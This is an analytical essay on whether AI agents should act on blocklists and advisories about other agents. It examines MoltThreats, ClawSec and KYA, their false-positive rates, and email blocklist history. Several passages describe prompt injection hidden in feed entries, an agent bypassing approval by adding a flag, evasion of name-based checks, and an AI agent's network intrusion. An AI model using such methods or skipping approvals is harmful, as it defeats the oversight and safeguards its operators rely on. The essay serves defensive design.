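# Should Autonomous Agents Act on Machine-Readable Blocklists and Advisories About Other Agents?

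## What these lists are and what acting on them means

A machine-readable blocklist is a file or data service that names parties to refuse, in a format that software can fetch and apply without a person reading it. An advisory is a looser notice that describes a danger and usually recommends a response. Mail servers have used shared blocklists to refuse spam since the 1990s. AI agents are AI systems that call tools, send messages or spend money with little step-by-step human approval. They now have their own feeds, which are streams of entries that software fetches at intervals, and some of those entries concern other agents.

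This matters, for example, when agents buy software. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) describes an update to Amazon's software store that lets a company give an agent a budget and decide which purchases still need a person's approval. Matt Yanchyshyn, who runs the store, gave the example of an agent that needs a sign-in service for a website it is building. The agent picks a supplier and perhaps pays for a month without waiting for anyone.

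In an extended version of the example, the supplier also sells through an agent. The two agents have agreed on a price within budget, and the purchasing agent fetches a feed before it pays. A four-hour-old entry lists the supplier's agent as malicious for allegedly copying passwords while setting up another customer's account. The company wrote its purchasing rules to control spending, and none of them covers a listing.

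### Who knows what, and who stands to lose

The reporter is whoever submitted the accusation, here perhaps the other customer's agent. It may have seen the theft, or only seen an odd error and guessed. An anonymous reporter risks almost nothing, and a competitor of the supplier would gain from a false report. A company that reports its own agent's accident risks more. Axios noted in *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* that SAFE, a proposed exchange for confidential reports of AI incidents, has no formal safe harbour for companies that come forward.

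The publisher decides what enters the feed. It can compare the report with others and with the reporter's record, but it probably never saw the exchange. Missing an attacker and wrongly accusing a supplier both damage its reputation, though perhaps not equally, since the feed's readers are its customers and the supplier is not. Some systems may have no publisher. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a hypothetical agent that checks a shared reputation pool before dealing with a counterparty. The agents themselves supply the reports, and no operator is accountable for the resulting score.

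The consuming agent, which reads the feed, is the purchaser in this example. It has the details of the deal: the price, the data the supplier would hold, and how easily the company could back out. Its only information about the accusation is the entry itself. It also has nothing to lose, since Reid and colleagues observe that deterrents such as dismissal and liability do not apply to agents. The operator, the company that runs the agent and sets its permissions, bears the loss from a bad decision. The operator knows how much risk it will accept, but it may learn of the listing only afterwards, when its website has a compromised login page or none.

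The firm behind the listed agent is well placed to find out whether the charge is true, but it may be the last to hear of it, because it sees only customers' agents breaking off without explanation. For the purchasing company, a wrongful refusal means some delay and a second-choice supplier, while the supplier could lose the business of everyone who reads the feed. None of the parties deciding whether to believe the entry bears that loss.

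### Four kinds of signal

The entry in the example is a third party's accusation that the agent did something. Such accusations are hard to check afterwards. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, whom Muncaster (2026) quoted in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, pointed out that agents' failures are often behavioural and non-deterministic, with no signature to match and no fix to deploy. An agent that copied passwords one day may behave perfectly when an investigator repeats the exchange the next. Security firms are wary even of listings that describe much simpler things than conduct. In its *threat intelligence* guide, Datadog advises against blocking traffic based on internet addresses and domains alone, with few exceptions, partly because an address's reputation can change within a day.

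An advisory about a flaw is a claim about a product. It might warn that older versions of the supplier's login component leak session data. Anyone with a copy can test that claim, and the supplier can fix the flaw with an update. The advisory implies nothing about the supplier's honesty. It describes what an attacker could do, though usually no attacker has done it. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck, in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), counted 100,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026 and known attacks on 1,363 of them. A purchasing agent would do better to check which version a supplier runs than to refuse every supplier with a published flaw, which would soon leave it with too few suppliers.

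A reputation score, a number computed from many reports, is more like a forecast of an agent's behavior than an accusation. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) proposes scores that combine response delays, error rates and safety violations, so that agents can collectively shun "clumsy or malicious" ones. A low score could therefore mean that the supplier's agent steals passwords, or only that it is slow. High scores are also less reliable when a lot is at stake. In the economic model of *Tempting the Agent* (2026), people entrust more business to an agent with a better reputation, which increases what it could take by cheating once. Under some conditions, reputation alone does not keep the agent honest, and financial penalties are also needed.

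Revocation comes from the party that granted the authority. Suppose the issuer withdraws the credential that lets an agent sell on a supplier's behalf. The purchasing agent doesn't have to weigh conflicting testimony, because the credential is no longer valid. This is a strong reason to stop dealing through the selling agent, but only weak evidence that it is malicious, since revocation can be routine. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists a finished task, a cancelled workflow and a change of model among the triggers, alongside leaked credentials and abnormal behaviour. Revocation also doesn't always end the danger. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes it from permanently removing an agent's identity, since a compromised agent that has lost only its active session may keep its registration and the trust relationships that go with it.

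*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that, at common law, a company that has held an agent out as authorised stays bound to a third party who deals with the agent in good faith and without notice that its authority has been revoked. If a purchasing agent has already fetched the revocation notice, its operator could hardly claim ignorance of it, so reading the feed probably changes the operator's legal position even if the agent does nothing with what it read.

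These differences are reasons to give revocation the most weight on the narrow point it settles, to check advisories, and to investigate further after a lone accusation. Revocation is the best-grounded of these signals but also the scarcest. Reid and colleagues found no widely trusted issuer of credentials for agents, and no reliable way to notify everyone who might accept a credential when it lapses. One feed may also carry several kinds of signal in a single format. MoltThreats, a feed described on the agent add-on directory ClawHub, has categories for both fraud and vulnerabilities, and includes instructions for the reading agent to block, require approval or log.

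### From a log entry to a refusal

The purchasing agent has at least six options, including blocking, requiring approval and logging, and their drawbacks depend on whether the entry is true.

| Response | What the purchasing agent does | If the supplier is innocent | If the supplier is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Buys, and records the entry | No harm | The supplier gets the passwords, and the operator can later trace how |
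| Extra checks | Asks for evidence, looks for a second source | A short delay | The checks may expose the supplier, if they bear on the charge |
| Reduced permissions | Starts a trial with dummy accounts | A slower launch | The supplier gets little worth stealing |
| Ask a person | Holds the purchase until someone decides | Hours or days of delay | Safe, if the person has the time and the facts |
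| Refuse | Chooses another supplier | A lost sale and a second-choice product | This supplier does no harm |
| Pass the warning on | Alerts other agents or files its own report | Lost sales to customers who never dealt with the supplier | Others may learn in time |

Extra checks have become faster. Adam Markowitz, who heads the compliance company Drata, told Shao that a security review can cover 50 to 60 requirements and that an agent cuts weeks of correspondence to minutes. But Markowitz sells such reviews, and the supplier provides the documents under review. Even a genuine audit report on a company's general security controls might not show whether its sales agent copied passwords last night.

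Passing the warning on differs from the other responses because its effects fall outside the transaction. Agents sometimes do this unprompted. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), one agent warned another about a suspicious request, and both became more cautious. But a purchasing agent that repeats an accusation is reporting something it did not observe, and another reader could easily mistake the repeat for independent confirmation.

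The question is which of these responses an agent may take alone, without a person approving the particular step. The agent may still be following instructions given in advance. Reid and colleagues recommend that operators set a policy on which unfamiliar counterparties their agents may deal with, at what stakes, after what verification and when to withdraw, and suggest requiring approval for irreversible or high-value commitments. An agent that refuses a supplier under such a policy is carrying out its operator's decision, but if it refuses because of an instruction in a feed, it is carrying out the publisher's decision.

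Companies already draw a line of this kind for spending. Bill Fitzgerald of Vanta, another compliance company, told Shao to expect fully autonomous buying for small, frequent purchases and a human in the loop for deals of seven figures and up. But price is a poor guide to the danger in a listing. A sign-in service, for example, costs very little per month but controls access to every customer's account.

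### False positives and base rates

A false positive is an entry, or a resulting block, that affects a harmless party. A missed threat is a malicious party that the feed leaves out. How often an entry is right depends on both the feed's accuracy and the base rate, which is how common malicious agents are.

Suppose 10,000 suppliers' agents are trading and 100 of them are malicious, a base rate of 1%. A feed catches 90 of the 100 but also wrongly lists 2% of the 9,900 harmless ones, which is 198. Only 90 of its 288 entries are correct, so a purchasing agent that meets a listed supplier has less than a one in three chance of facing a malicious one. Yet the publisher can truthfully advertise that the feed catches 90% of malicious agents and wrongly lists only 2% of harmless ones. If the base rate were 10% and the feed's error rates stayed the same, it would list 900 malicious agents and 180 harmless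 ones, and five entries in six would be correct.

The absence of an entry is more informative in the first case. Of the 9,712 agents that the feed leaves out, 10 are malicious, or about one in a thousand. The publisher could reduce the 198 wrong listings by requiring more evidence, but it would then also miss some of the 90 malicious agents it now catches. These counts also don't reflect how unevenly trade is spread among agents. If one of the 198 is a supplier that half the market uses, listing it could block more purchases than the other 197 wrong listings combined.

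### The case for acting automatically, and the case against

The case for automatic action is that harm can spread faster than people can review it. Columbus (2026), in *AI agents are making breakout time obsolete*, reported an intrusion at an Argentine healthcare organisation, traced by the security company CrowdStrike. Twenty-nine seconds after the network's defences blocked its first attempt, the attacker's AI agent changed tactics and went for the server that controls logins. Seventeen minutes later it had taken five password hashes, the scrambled forms in which systems store passwords. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, reported a similar warning from Microsoft. These were break-ins, not purchases, and in the Argentine case an automatic block delayed the attacker by only half a minute. Still, a reviewer who opens the queue the next morning would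 be too late to stop an attack that fast. The harm can also spread beyond one victim. Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, argues that network effects among interacting agents can rapidly spread privacy breaches and poisoned data. If the accusation against the sign-in supplier is true, every purchase made while someone checks the accusation exposes another set of customers.

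The case against is that mistakes spread just as fast. Reid and colleagues describe how many agents can act independently on the same reputation signal, with each agent's action becoming part of the signal the next one reads. A wrongly listed supplier would lose sales, and a scoring system might count the broken-off deals as further evidence against it. Rushed defences can cause harm in neighbouring fields too. After outages at banks and airlines in November 2026, experts told The Straits Times that rushed security patches were likely a major factor, though the causes remained unclear. Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security said that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without full testing, and that this "speed and scale of change is itself a source of failure". Like blocklist entries, patches are protective measures that many organisations apply at once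 on someone else's word. If the accusation against the sign-in supplier is false, its customers' agents could all leave before anyone at the publisher rechecks the report.

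## Feeds that AI agents already read

Few feeds written for AI agents could have included the accusation against the sign-in supplier's agent. Most of their entries concern things an agent installs or connects to. Some name skills, which are packages of instructions and code that give an agent a new ability. Others name servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. PromptIntel's *MoltThreats* (2026) documents the whole process, from report to refusal. It is itself a skill for the open-source agent OpenClaw. The latest version on ClawHub is 0.6.3, from 11 February 2026, although the file inside is still numbered 0.6.2.

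### One report's path through MoltThreats

PromptIntel's sample report describes an MCP server named get-weather-data. The server requests the agent's environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and keys, and sends the keys to an address on webhook.site. Webhook.site is a public service that gives anyone a temporary web address and displays whatever arrives there.

An agent that notices the theft fills in eight required fields: a title, a category, a severity, a confidence value, a description, a list of indicators, a fingerprint for the behaviour and a recommendation to other agents. The agent chooses the confidence value, from 0 to 1. PromptIntel suggests 0.9 or more for direct observation and 0.5 to 0.7 for something suspicious but unclear. The recommendation starts with BLOCK, APPROVE or LOG, followed by a condition. PromptIntel calls it "the instruction other agents will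 execute" and rejects vague ones such as "be careful".

Before filing a report, the agent checks the published entries in the same category for duplicates. It files only if it has something new to add and its user approves, and it can file at most five reports an hour. PromptIntel then merges reports that share a fingerprint and requires that several agents have observed the behaviour, though it doesn't state how many. It also considers the confidence values and how the reports are spread over time. Human maintainers review what remains, and only approved entries reach other agents.

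The merging step may not work as described. The fingerprint has to be a version 4 UUID, which software generates at random, so two agents that independently saw the same theft would submit different fingerprints. Maintainers would have to match the two reports by their text or indicators. If two reports had the same fingerprint, it is more likely that one reporter copied from the other, which is weaker confirmation.

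Agents that use the feed check it every 48 hours and copy its entries into SHIELD.md, a local policy file whose format comes from Nova Hunting's *shield.md*. Each agent loads the file into its context, the text its language model uses to choose the next step.

### From an entry to a decision

The agent must write out a short decision before it installs or runs a skill, calls a tool, contacts an MCP server, makes a network request or reads a secret. These rules govern the decision:

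- An entry counts only if nobody has revoked it and its expiry time has not passed.
- The entry's category must fit the event, and the event must meet the condition in the recommendation. The agent may fall back on exact strings in the title or description, but it must never infer a match.
- On "log", the agent continues. On "require approval", it asks one yes-or-no question and stops. On "block", it reports the matching entry and stops.
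- If several entries match, block overrides require approval, and require approval overrides log.
- At a confidence of 0.85 or more, the listed action applies. Below 0.85 the agent asks for approval, unless the entry is a block of critical severity, which still applies as a block.
- With no match the agent logs and continues. If it is uncertain, it asks for approval.
- The context holds at most 25 active entries, with preference for blocks of critical or high severity.

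When a request is blocked, the agent also loses permission to call tools, use the network, read secrets or run skills. An agent that encounters a listed domain halfway through building a website therefore has to abandon the whole job.

The user must consent before the first block takes effect. That consent also covers entries written later, so the agent may enforce new blocks from later polls without asking again, though it must tell the user what it has added. The user can withdraw consent, which turns blocks into approval requests, or disable enforcement.

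Even that consent depends on the version and on the agent's cooperation. Version 0.6.0 of PromptIntel's *MoltThreats* (2026), dated three days before the current version, has no consent rules, and another skill directory carries a copy of it. An automated ClawHub scan found a rule in version 0.6.3 that the model may not start the skill by itself, but the directory's settings allow it to. The rule therefore works only if the agent follows it. The scan rated the skill "suspicious" and advised users to have an override for false positives, but ClawHub's later record lists the skill as clean.

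The 25-entry limit also restricts which threats the agent can recognise. If a feed had 300 active entries, 275 would be outside the context, and an event matching one of those would appear to have no match. The agent is supposed to load the entries its current task requires, but it cannot always know in advance which domains a task will involve. The preference for severe blocks also gives reporters a reason to rate their entries as critical.

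### The rules applied to sample entries

One of PromptIntel's sample rules blocks all outbound requests to webhook.site. It would stop the stolen keys from reaching the thief, but it would also stop a developer's agent from sending a test message to its own page there. The format allows a narrower rule that blocks only the thief's page, but the thief could open another within seconds. Cloudflare's *Indicator Feeds* describes a global allowlist that prevents some overly broad blocks by exempting popular domains such as bing.com, which customers' own threat feeds cannot override. The SHIELD.md rules have no such exemption.

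Another sample rule reads `BLOCK: skill name contains 'weather' AND requests credential access`. Many legitimate weather skills need a key for a forecasting service, so they would meet both conditions. The credential-stealing skill could evade the rule by returning under a name such as `get-forecast-data`. The format doesn't support the rule either, because its only operator is OR and it has no condition for requesting credentials. A strict program would probably reject the line. A language model might apply it as written, or it might keep only the half that the format supports and block every skill with "weather" in its name.

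Such rules also appear in *shield-v0.md*, the policy file of a project that uses OpenClaw, which contains ten entries drawn from MoltThreats and two other sources. The first is a weather rule with the unsupported AND. Others block any skill with "shell" or "reverse" in its name, and every read of .env, a file where many programs keep their keys. Another blocks prompts that contain the words "send your API key". MoltThreats' security warning contains exactly those words because it tells agents to send the key only to PromptIntel, so an agent that applied the rule literally would block the instructions of the feed it relies on.

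The confidence threshold has some odd results, as these hypothetical entries show.

| Confidence | Severity | Listed action | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Critical | Block | Blocks |
| 0.84 | High | Block | Asks for approval |
| 0.50 | Critical | Block | Blocks |
| 0.90 | Medium | Log | Continues |
| 0.60 | Medium | Log | Asks for approval |

In the third row, a reporter who found something "suspicious but unclear" triggers a full block by rating it critical. If confidence were an accurate probability, half of these blocks would fall on harmless parties. One argument for the exception is that even a small chance of losing a master password may matter more than an interrupted task. But an approval request would also hold back the password, so the exception adds protection only where the person asked would wrongly say yes, or where nobody can be trusted to answer carefully.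 The last row is probably a drafting error, because the rule as written makes a doubtful log entry more disruptive than a confident one. Maintainers who notice such values could correct them before publication.

The 48-hour poll weakens the argument that agents should block automatically because it is faster. If entries appear at random times, an agent learns of a new one a day late on average, on top of the time PromptIntel takes to confirm and review it. The intruder in the Argentine case needed only minutes, so automatic blocking cannot make up for that delay. Once the entry is in the local file, a block and an approval request both stop the dangerous action immediately, so speed is no reason to prefer the block. Corrections are delayed too. If PromptIntel revokes a wrong entry an hour after an agent's poll, that agent may go on enforcing it for another 47 hours. Entries can expire without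 a poll because the agent already has the date, but all ten entries in the project's policy file expire on 31 December 2026, more than nine months after the file's last update.

### ClawSec: a signed feed with approval before removal

Prompt Security's *ClawSec Suite* leaves the final decision to the user. Its feed combines public vulnerability records, community advisories that have passed review, and provisional GitHub advisories that have no official vulnerability number yet (Prompt Security, *ClawSec Feed*, 2026). A sample entry in an older version of the feed describes a skill named helper-plus as sending user data to an outside server, lists the affected versions, and recommends immediate removal.

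Prompt Security signs the feed, and by default ClawSec's software rejects any copy whose signature it cannot verify. A valid signature shows that the entry came from Prompt Security and that nobody altered it on the way, but it isn't evidence that helper-plus stole anything.

When a user asks for a skill, a script checks it against the feed. If nothing matches, installation proceeds. If an advisory matches, the script displays it and exits, and the user must confirm a second time. The user must also explicitly approve the removal of an installed skill. A false entry can therefore delay an installation or cause a needless warning, but it cannot remove a working skill without the user's consent. ClawHub's *clawsec-feed* (2026), an automated audit of the feed, likewise recommends that users treat advisories as prompts for review rather than as automatic instructions.

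The approval step is less secure than the matching. After the user agrees, the agent reruns the script with an extra flag. Nothing in the documented procedure prevents an agent from adding the flag without asking, so approval still depends on the model following its instructions.

ClawSec handles false alarms better than SHIELD.md. A user can suppress one advisory for one skill, with a written reason and a date, and keep every other warning active. Users may need this often, because a request without a version number matches any advisory that mentions the skill's name, so a warning about an old version also holds up the repaired one. ClawSec also picks up new entries sooner than MoltThreats. It scans at the start of a session, and an optional scheduled job repeats the scan every six hours.

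### The KYA abuse database: a lookup by agent name

The KYA ("Know Your Agent") database could have listed the sign-in supplier's agent. *I built an abuse database for AI agents. It's free and open*, by the developer Michael Kayode Onyekwere, explains that the service takes an agent's name and returns the number of reports, their reasons, a severity and a recommendation such as "caution". Anyone can file a report without an account key, and Onyekwere does not mention any review before a report counts. The only evidence in the sample report is one sentence stating that the agent read a system password file through a tool.

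Here the party consulting the list is usually a tool server deciding whether to serve an agent. Thezenmonster's *mcp-trust-guard* provides code that checks the database before a tool runs. The code takes the agent's name from a field that the agent fills in itself, so a malicious agent can avoid its record by changing its name, and an honest agent can be judged by the record of another with the same name. In the documentation's example of a refusal, the server turns an agent away because of a single report.

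If the database is unreachable, Onyekwere's standalone abuse check fails open and does not stop the interaction. The guard's separate trust-score lookup fails closed in an outage by assigning a score of zero, which blocks the agent from every tool that requires a higher score. An operator who uses both would need to decide which failure is worse for each tool.

Some entries come from an automated scanner. In *We scanned 195 MCP packages for security issues. Here's what we found*, Thezenmonster reported that high and critical findings enter the database automatically. Thezenmonster singled out one package, @azure-devops/mcp, which scored 60 out of 100 and had two high findings. One was an installation script that changed the settings that determine where later packages come from, and the other was a reference to an address on the user's own machine, which Thezenmonster acknowledged was not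 necessarily malicious. A later example from AgentScore, the service behind the scanner, gives the package a score of 75 and a "moderate" rating.

The scanner has both raised false alarms and understated a real problem. *Four iteration rounds on a security scanner I run* (Onyekwere, 2026) reports that it flagged 31 packages for letting outsiders run commands. Onyekwere inspected five by hand and found that four were false matches, including a security tutorial's example of dangerous code, labelled as such. A later correction downgraded a real leak of credentials from critical to medium, because the scanner treated comments in a settings file as headings in a document. Five packages are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show why a scanner's finding needs to be checked before anyone makes an accusation based on it.

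Onyekwere left the old advisories at their original severity and added a correction notice at the top of the page. That is a good public record for human readers, but software that reads only the severity value could miss the notice.

### What the lists name, and who uses them

Of the three systems, only KYA lists agents by name. ClawSec lists skills and software vulnerabilities. MoltThreats accepts reports about a wider range of dangers, including MCP servers and fraud, but its rules can match only skill names, domains, web addresses and file paths, so the sample report about the MCP server get-weather-data has to treat the server as a skill. The project's policy file has an entry about agents that ask others for passwords on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but the entry matches the phrases they use, so it cannot single out one agent. Like KYA, systems such as ERC-8004 and Cairn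 concern agents themselves, and they turn agents' reports into reputation scores.

There is a little evidence of use. ClawHub's record for MoltThreats shows 3,085 downloads but only eight installations. On another directory, Prompt Security's *ClawSec Suite* (2026) has 867 installations and the separate feed has 243. Onyekwere's database was empty at launch, and AgentScore's tool for querying it from inside an agent has 83 weekly downloads. These figures don't show how often an agent has refused anything because of an entry. The project's policy file is more direct evidence, since someone adapted the rules to a particular installation and recorded where they fail.

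Blocking by the directory itself probably affects more agents, and it doesn't require the consuming agent to interpret a list. Unit 42 (2026), the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that ClawHub had begun scanning published skills and blocking downloads of those flagged as malicious. The researchers still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked, including one with a file inflated beyond the scanners' size limits. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

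### Enforcement by a model compared with enforcement by code

A mail server that checks a sender's address against a blocklist gets the same answer every time, but under SHIELD.md, a language model reads the entry, the rules and the planned action as text, and then writes its decision. Nova Hunting acknowledges that the model can ignore the policy and that its compliance varies between runs and between models. The model may not see a redirect or what a tool does internally. Its log is not an authoritative record, so an operator who investigates a wrongful block may learn only the reasons the model reported. Nova Hunting describes the current version as a guardrail against accidents, "not as a security boundary".

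A model could in principle use judgment that a simple program lacks. It might recognise that a weather skill is requesting an ordinary forecasting key and allow it. But SHIELD.md forbids inference and requires exact matching, which a program does more reliably.

A model may also follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in an entry's title or recommendation, because it reads that text alongside its user's instructions. This is a form of prompt injection, and it doesn't work on a mail server, which can only compare a listed domain with another domain. ClawHub's *MoltThreats* (2026) records that VirusTotal passed the skill in an audit but described its long instructions to the agent as a potential surface for prompt injection. According to skills.sh's *collecting-indicators-of-compromise* (2026), the security company Snyk gave a different skill a medium-risk warning because replies from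 public threat databases could influence its blocking decisions. Human review of MoltThreats entries reduces this danger if reviewers look for hidden instructions as well as false accusations.

A policy in the model's context also covers only what the model does. The project's policy file lists scheduled jobs, shell scripts and standalone programs that run outside the model. It gives the example of a maintenance script that downloads compromised code. That code could contact ngrok.io, a domain the policy blocks, and the request would never pass through the model. The policy covers agents started by the main agent only if they also load the file.

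Ordinary code can close much of this gap. In Tenable's *Threat Intel Toolkit*, a script looks up addresses and domains in ten feeds, and the model only interprets the results. If a feed is unreachable, the script returns "unknown", so the model doesn't mistake an outage for a clean record. NVIDIA's *How do I define an AI agent's security policy in a file* (2026) describes NemoClaw, whose policy file sets which files and network destinations an OpenClaw agent may reach. Security staff can review each change before it takes effect. A program that checked all outgoing traffic could block a request to ngrok.io from either the model or a script, and the wording of an entry could not override the block. Nova Hunting plans to move enforcement outside the model in the next version and keep the same entry format.

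Code can also match names incorrectly. The older ClawSec feed came with a script that searched for each installed skill's name anywhere in the list of affected skills, so a harmless skill named "helper" would trigger the warning about helper-plus. This error is at least repeatable, and a developer can find it and fix it for everyone. Code also can't repair a bad entry. It would enforce the rule against webhook.site as strictly on the developer as on the thief, whereas a model might have overlooked the rule. The broader the rule, the stronger the case for having the code hold the request and ask a person. The model can still help by explaining what the agent was trying to send and why.

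## How accurate spam blocklists and threat feeds have been

The result of enforcing an entry depends on whether the entry is right, regardless of whether a model or a program enforces it. The feeds written for AI agents are too new and too little used to show how often their entries are right, but email blocklists have a much longer record. *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012) dates the first public blocklist distributed through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses, to 1997. Researchers have since measured many such lists, along with the broader threat feeds that companies use to block attackers' addresses, domains and files.

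### How a mail server checks a sender

A DNSBL is a blocklist that mail servers query through DNS. Spamhaus' *DNSBL Usage* explains how to query Zen, the publisher's combined list of internet addresses. A lookup has five steps:

1. A sending server connects to the receiving server, which sees the sender's internet address, for example 192.0.2.25.
2. The receiving server reverses the four numbers and adds the name of the list, which gives `25.2.0.192.zen.spamhaus.org`.
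3. It looks up that name in DNS, much as a browser looks up a website.
4. If the address is not on the list, the reply is NXDOMAIN, meaning that no such name exists. If it is, the reply is a code in the form of an internet address. The code 127.0.0.2 stands for a source of spam, 127.0.0.4 for a machine infected with malware, and 127.0.0.10 for an address that should not send mail directly.
5. The receiving server accepts or refuses the message. After a refusal the sender gets a notice that gives the cause.

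All this takes milliseconds and happens before the message itself arrives, so it costs far less than scanning the contents.

The codes matter because an entry can be right for one purpose and wrong for another. For example, the code 127.0.0.10 covers home broadband connections, whose users normally send mail through their provider's server. It doesn't mean that anyone has sent spam. Spamhaus warns that a website that turned away visitors because of this code would block many legitimate users. Other codes indicate errors, such as too many queries, and a server that treats every reply as a listing would refuse everyone. A misspelt list name or an abandoned list can have the same effect.

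A server can refuse a message because of one listing, or it can add the listing to a score. Suppose a filter refuses messages that reach five points and gives three points for a listing. It accepts an ordinary message from a listed sender but refuses one that also contains a suspicious link worth three points. A wrong listing then does not block a message by itself. However, the filter also accepts ordinary-looking messages from listed spammers, and the server has to receive and examine every message in full.

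A single publisher's blocklist entry is often enough to stop an email. For *HADES Attack*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) searched 190 million notices of failed delivery that a large Chinese email provider received over 15 months. They found 307,244 receiving domains that used a DNSBL, including 53 of the 100 busiest, and about 95% of these domains relied on a single list. The researchers also sent mail from a listed address to 15 popular email providers, and seven of them refused more than 99% of it.

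### Four measures and the missing truth

Li, Dunn and colleagues, in *Reading the Tea Leaves*, define a set of measures for comparing threat feeds. Four of them matter most here:

- **Coverage** is the share of all threats of a given kind that appear in the feed.
- **Accuracy** is the share of the feed's entries that belong there. The remaining entries are false positives.
- **Delay** is the time between the start of the malicious activity and the appearance of the entry.
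- **Overlap** is the share of one feed's entries that also appear in another. For feeds A and B it is |A ∩ B| / |A|, so a small feed can overlap heavily with a large one while the large one barely overlaps with it.

Nobody has a complete list of attackers, so researchers estimate a feed's coverage by comparing it with some large independent sensor. Accuracy is harder to measure, because an address that looks harmless today may have attacked someone last week. Li, Dunn and colleagues therefore counted only entries that were almost certainly wrong or unusable, such as the addresses of popular websites, which gives a minimum for the error. Even this count can mislead, because some unusable entries may be deliberate. In one paid spam feed, 78.7% of new addresses were unreachable on the internet, but the publisher may have included them on purpose, since some spam lists include dormant address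 ranges that spammers own.

Delay is similarly hard to measure because researchers rarely know when an attack began. They usually measure how far one feed trails another, which misses any delay the feeds share. Overlap can be measured without knowing which entries are correct, but it is hard to interpret. Two feeds may agree because one copied from the other, or disagree because one is wrong or their sensors are in different places.

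### What the lists miss

Li, Dunn and colleagues collected 47 feeds of internet addresses between December 2017 and July 2018. To test coverage, they used a "network telescope", a block of more than 16 million mostly unused addresses. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to contact these, so a machine that contacts many of them in quick succession is probably scanning the internet for targets. Over three months the telescope recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses, and all the feeds that list scanners together contained 1.7% of them. The feeds listed only about 10% even of the machines that had probed more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day. Some machines were probably counted more than once because they changed address, but such changes are also a problem for anyone who relies on the feeds.

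Coverage can be much better for a narrower kind of threat. *BotScan* (2026) describes a tool that probes the internet for servers that criminals use to control hijacked devices. The researchers looked up 183 live servers in three well-known services. VirusTotal, which combines the verdicts of many security companies, had a warning from at least one company for 144 of them (79%). URLhaus listed 132 (72%), and IBM's X-Force rated only 30 as malicious (16%). The researchers counted the other 153 as "benign" in IBM's data, but that label covered every address below a certain risk score, so IBM may have had no data on some of them. An agent using these services could easily make the same mistake and treat a missing record as evidence that a server is safe.

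Entries also arrive late. Li, Dunn and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Ramachandran and colleagues in which 20% of spammers were still missing from spam lists after 30 days. In their own data, the typical scanning feed listed an address one to three days after the telescope first detected it. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found that two phishing lists, PhishTank and OpenPhish, added domains a median of about four days after the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, had detected them. The average delays were more than five months because a minority of domains took extremely long.

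More expensive threat feeds aren't obviously better. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared the feeds of two leading vendors, in a market where subscriptions cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. For the 22 attacker groups that both vendors claimed to track, on average only 2.5% to 4.0% of a group's indicators appeared in both feeds, depending on the type of indicator. When both vendors listed the same indicator, one listed it more than a month after the other on average.

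Low overlap between feeds suggests low coverage. In a separate comparison covering five months, 13% of the first vendor's indicators also appeared in the second vendor's feed. If the first feed were a random sample of everything the attackers used, the second would cover about 13% of the total. Feeds aren't random samples, though. Vendors that watch different customers see different attacks, which reduces the overlap, so the true coverage could be higher. But it would have to be several times higher before finding no match in the feed could give a customer much reassurance.

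Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 professionals who used paid feeds, and few seemed troubled by this. They cared more about saving their analysts' time, and liked small, selective feeds because these raised fewer false alarms. Fourteen people, most of them in the Netherlands, can't represent the whole market. Still, their answers suggest that publishers face more pressure to avoid false alarms than to find every threat, because analysts notice a false alarm but not an attack that no feed reported.

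Low overlap is also an argument for sharing, because each contributor may know something the others don't. *Helping hands*, by Bouwman and Le Pochat, studied a volunteer community that pooled threat data during the COVID-19 pandemic. Existing systems had already detected 58.4% of the domains on the community's blocklist when it listed them, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19, so the volunteers added more where the threat was new.

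Li, Dunn and colleagues found that in four of their six categories, including malware and spam, more than 97% of the entries appeared in just one feed. An agent that tried to avoid errors by blocking only when two feeds agreed would ignore nearly all of those entries, whether they were right or wrong.

### How often they block the wrong party

Some feeds have listed addresses that almost nobody would want to block. Li, Dunn and colleagues found addresses belonging to GitHub, Dropbox and Bing, and 21 of the 47 feeds listed at least one address of a consistently popular site. About 1.5% of one paid malware feed, or 3,489 addresses, belonged to content delivery networks, whose servers each carry many unrelated websites. Larger feeds were no more accurate than smaller ones. The file-hash feeds did better on this test, with known harmless programs making up less than 1% of each.

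The best evidence in favour of blocklists comes from email. In Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam Email Security Comparative Review* (2021), an independent test, the blocklist product Abusix Mail Intelligence caught 98.77% of spam and blocked none of about 2,900 legitimate messages. It also blocked 3.9% of newsletters. Abusix supplied some of the test spam, but its product also caught 98.03% of the spam supplied by Project Honey Pot.

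Complete filters, which combine lists with other checks, do better still. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) tested 11 products in May 2026 on 97,781 spam messages and 1,177 legitimate ones. Eight caught more than 99.8% of the spam and refused no legitimate messages. Half of the companies that took part kept their results private, so the published results may make filters look better than they are. The test also included too few legitimate messages to prove that errors are extremely rare. If a filter wrongly refused a fraction *p* of legitimate mail, the chance of seeing no errors in the test would be (1 − *p*)^1,177, which falls below 5% only when *p* is above about 0.25%. A filter that made no errors in the test could therefore still refuse up to 25 legitimate messages a day at a company that receives 10,000.

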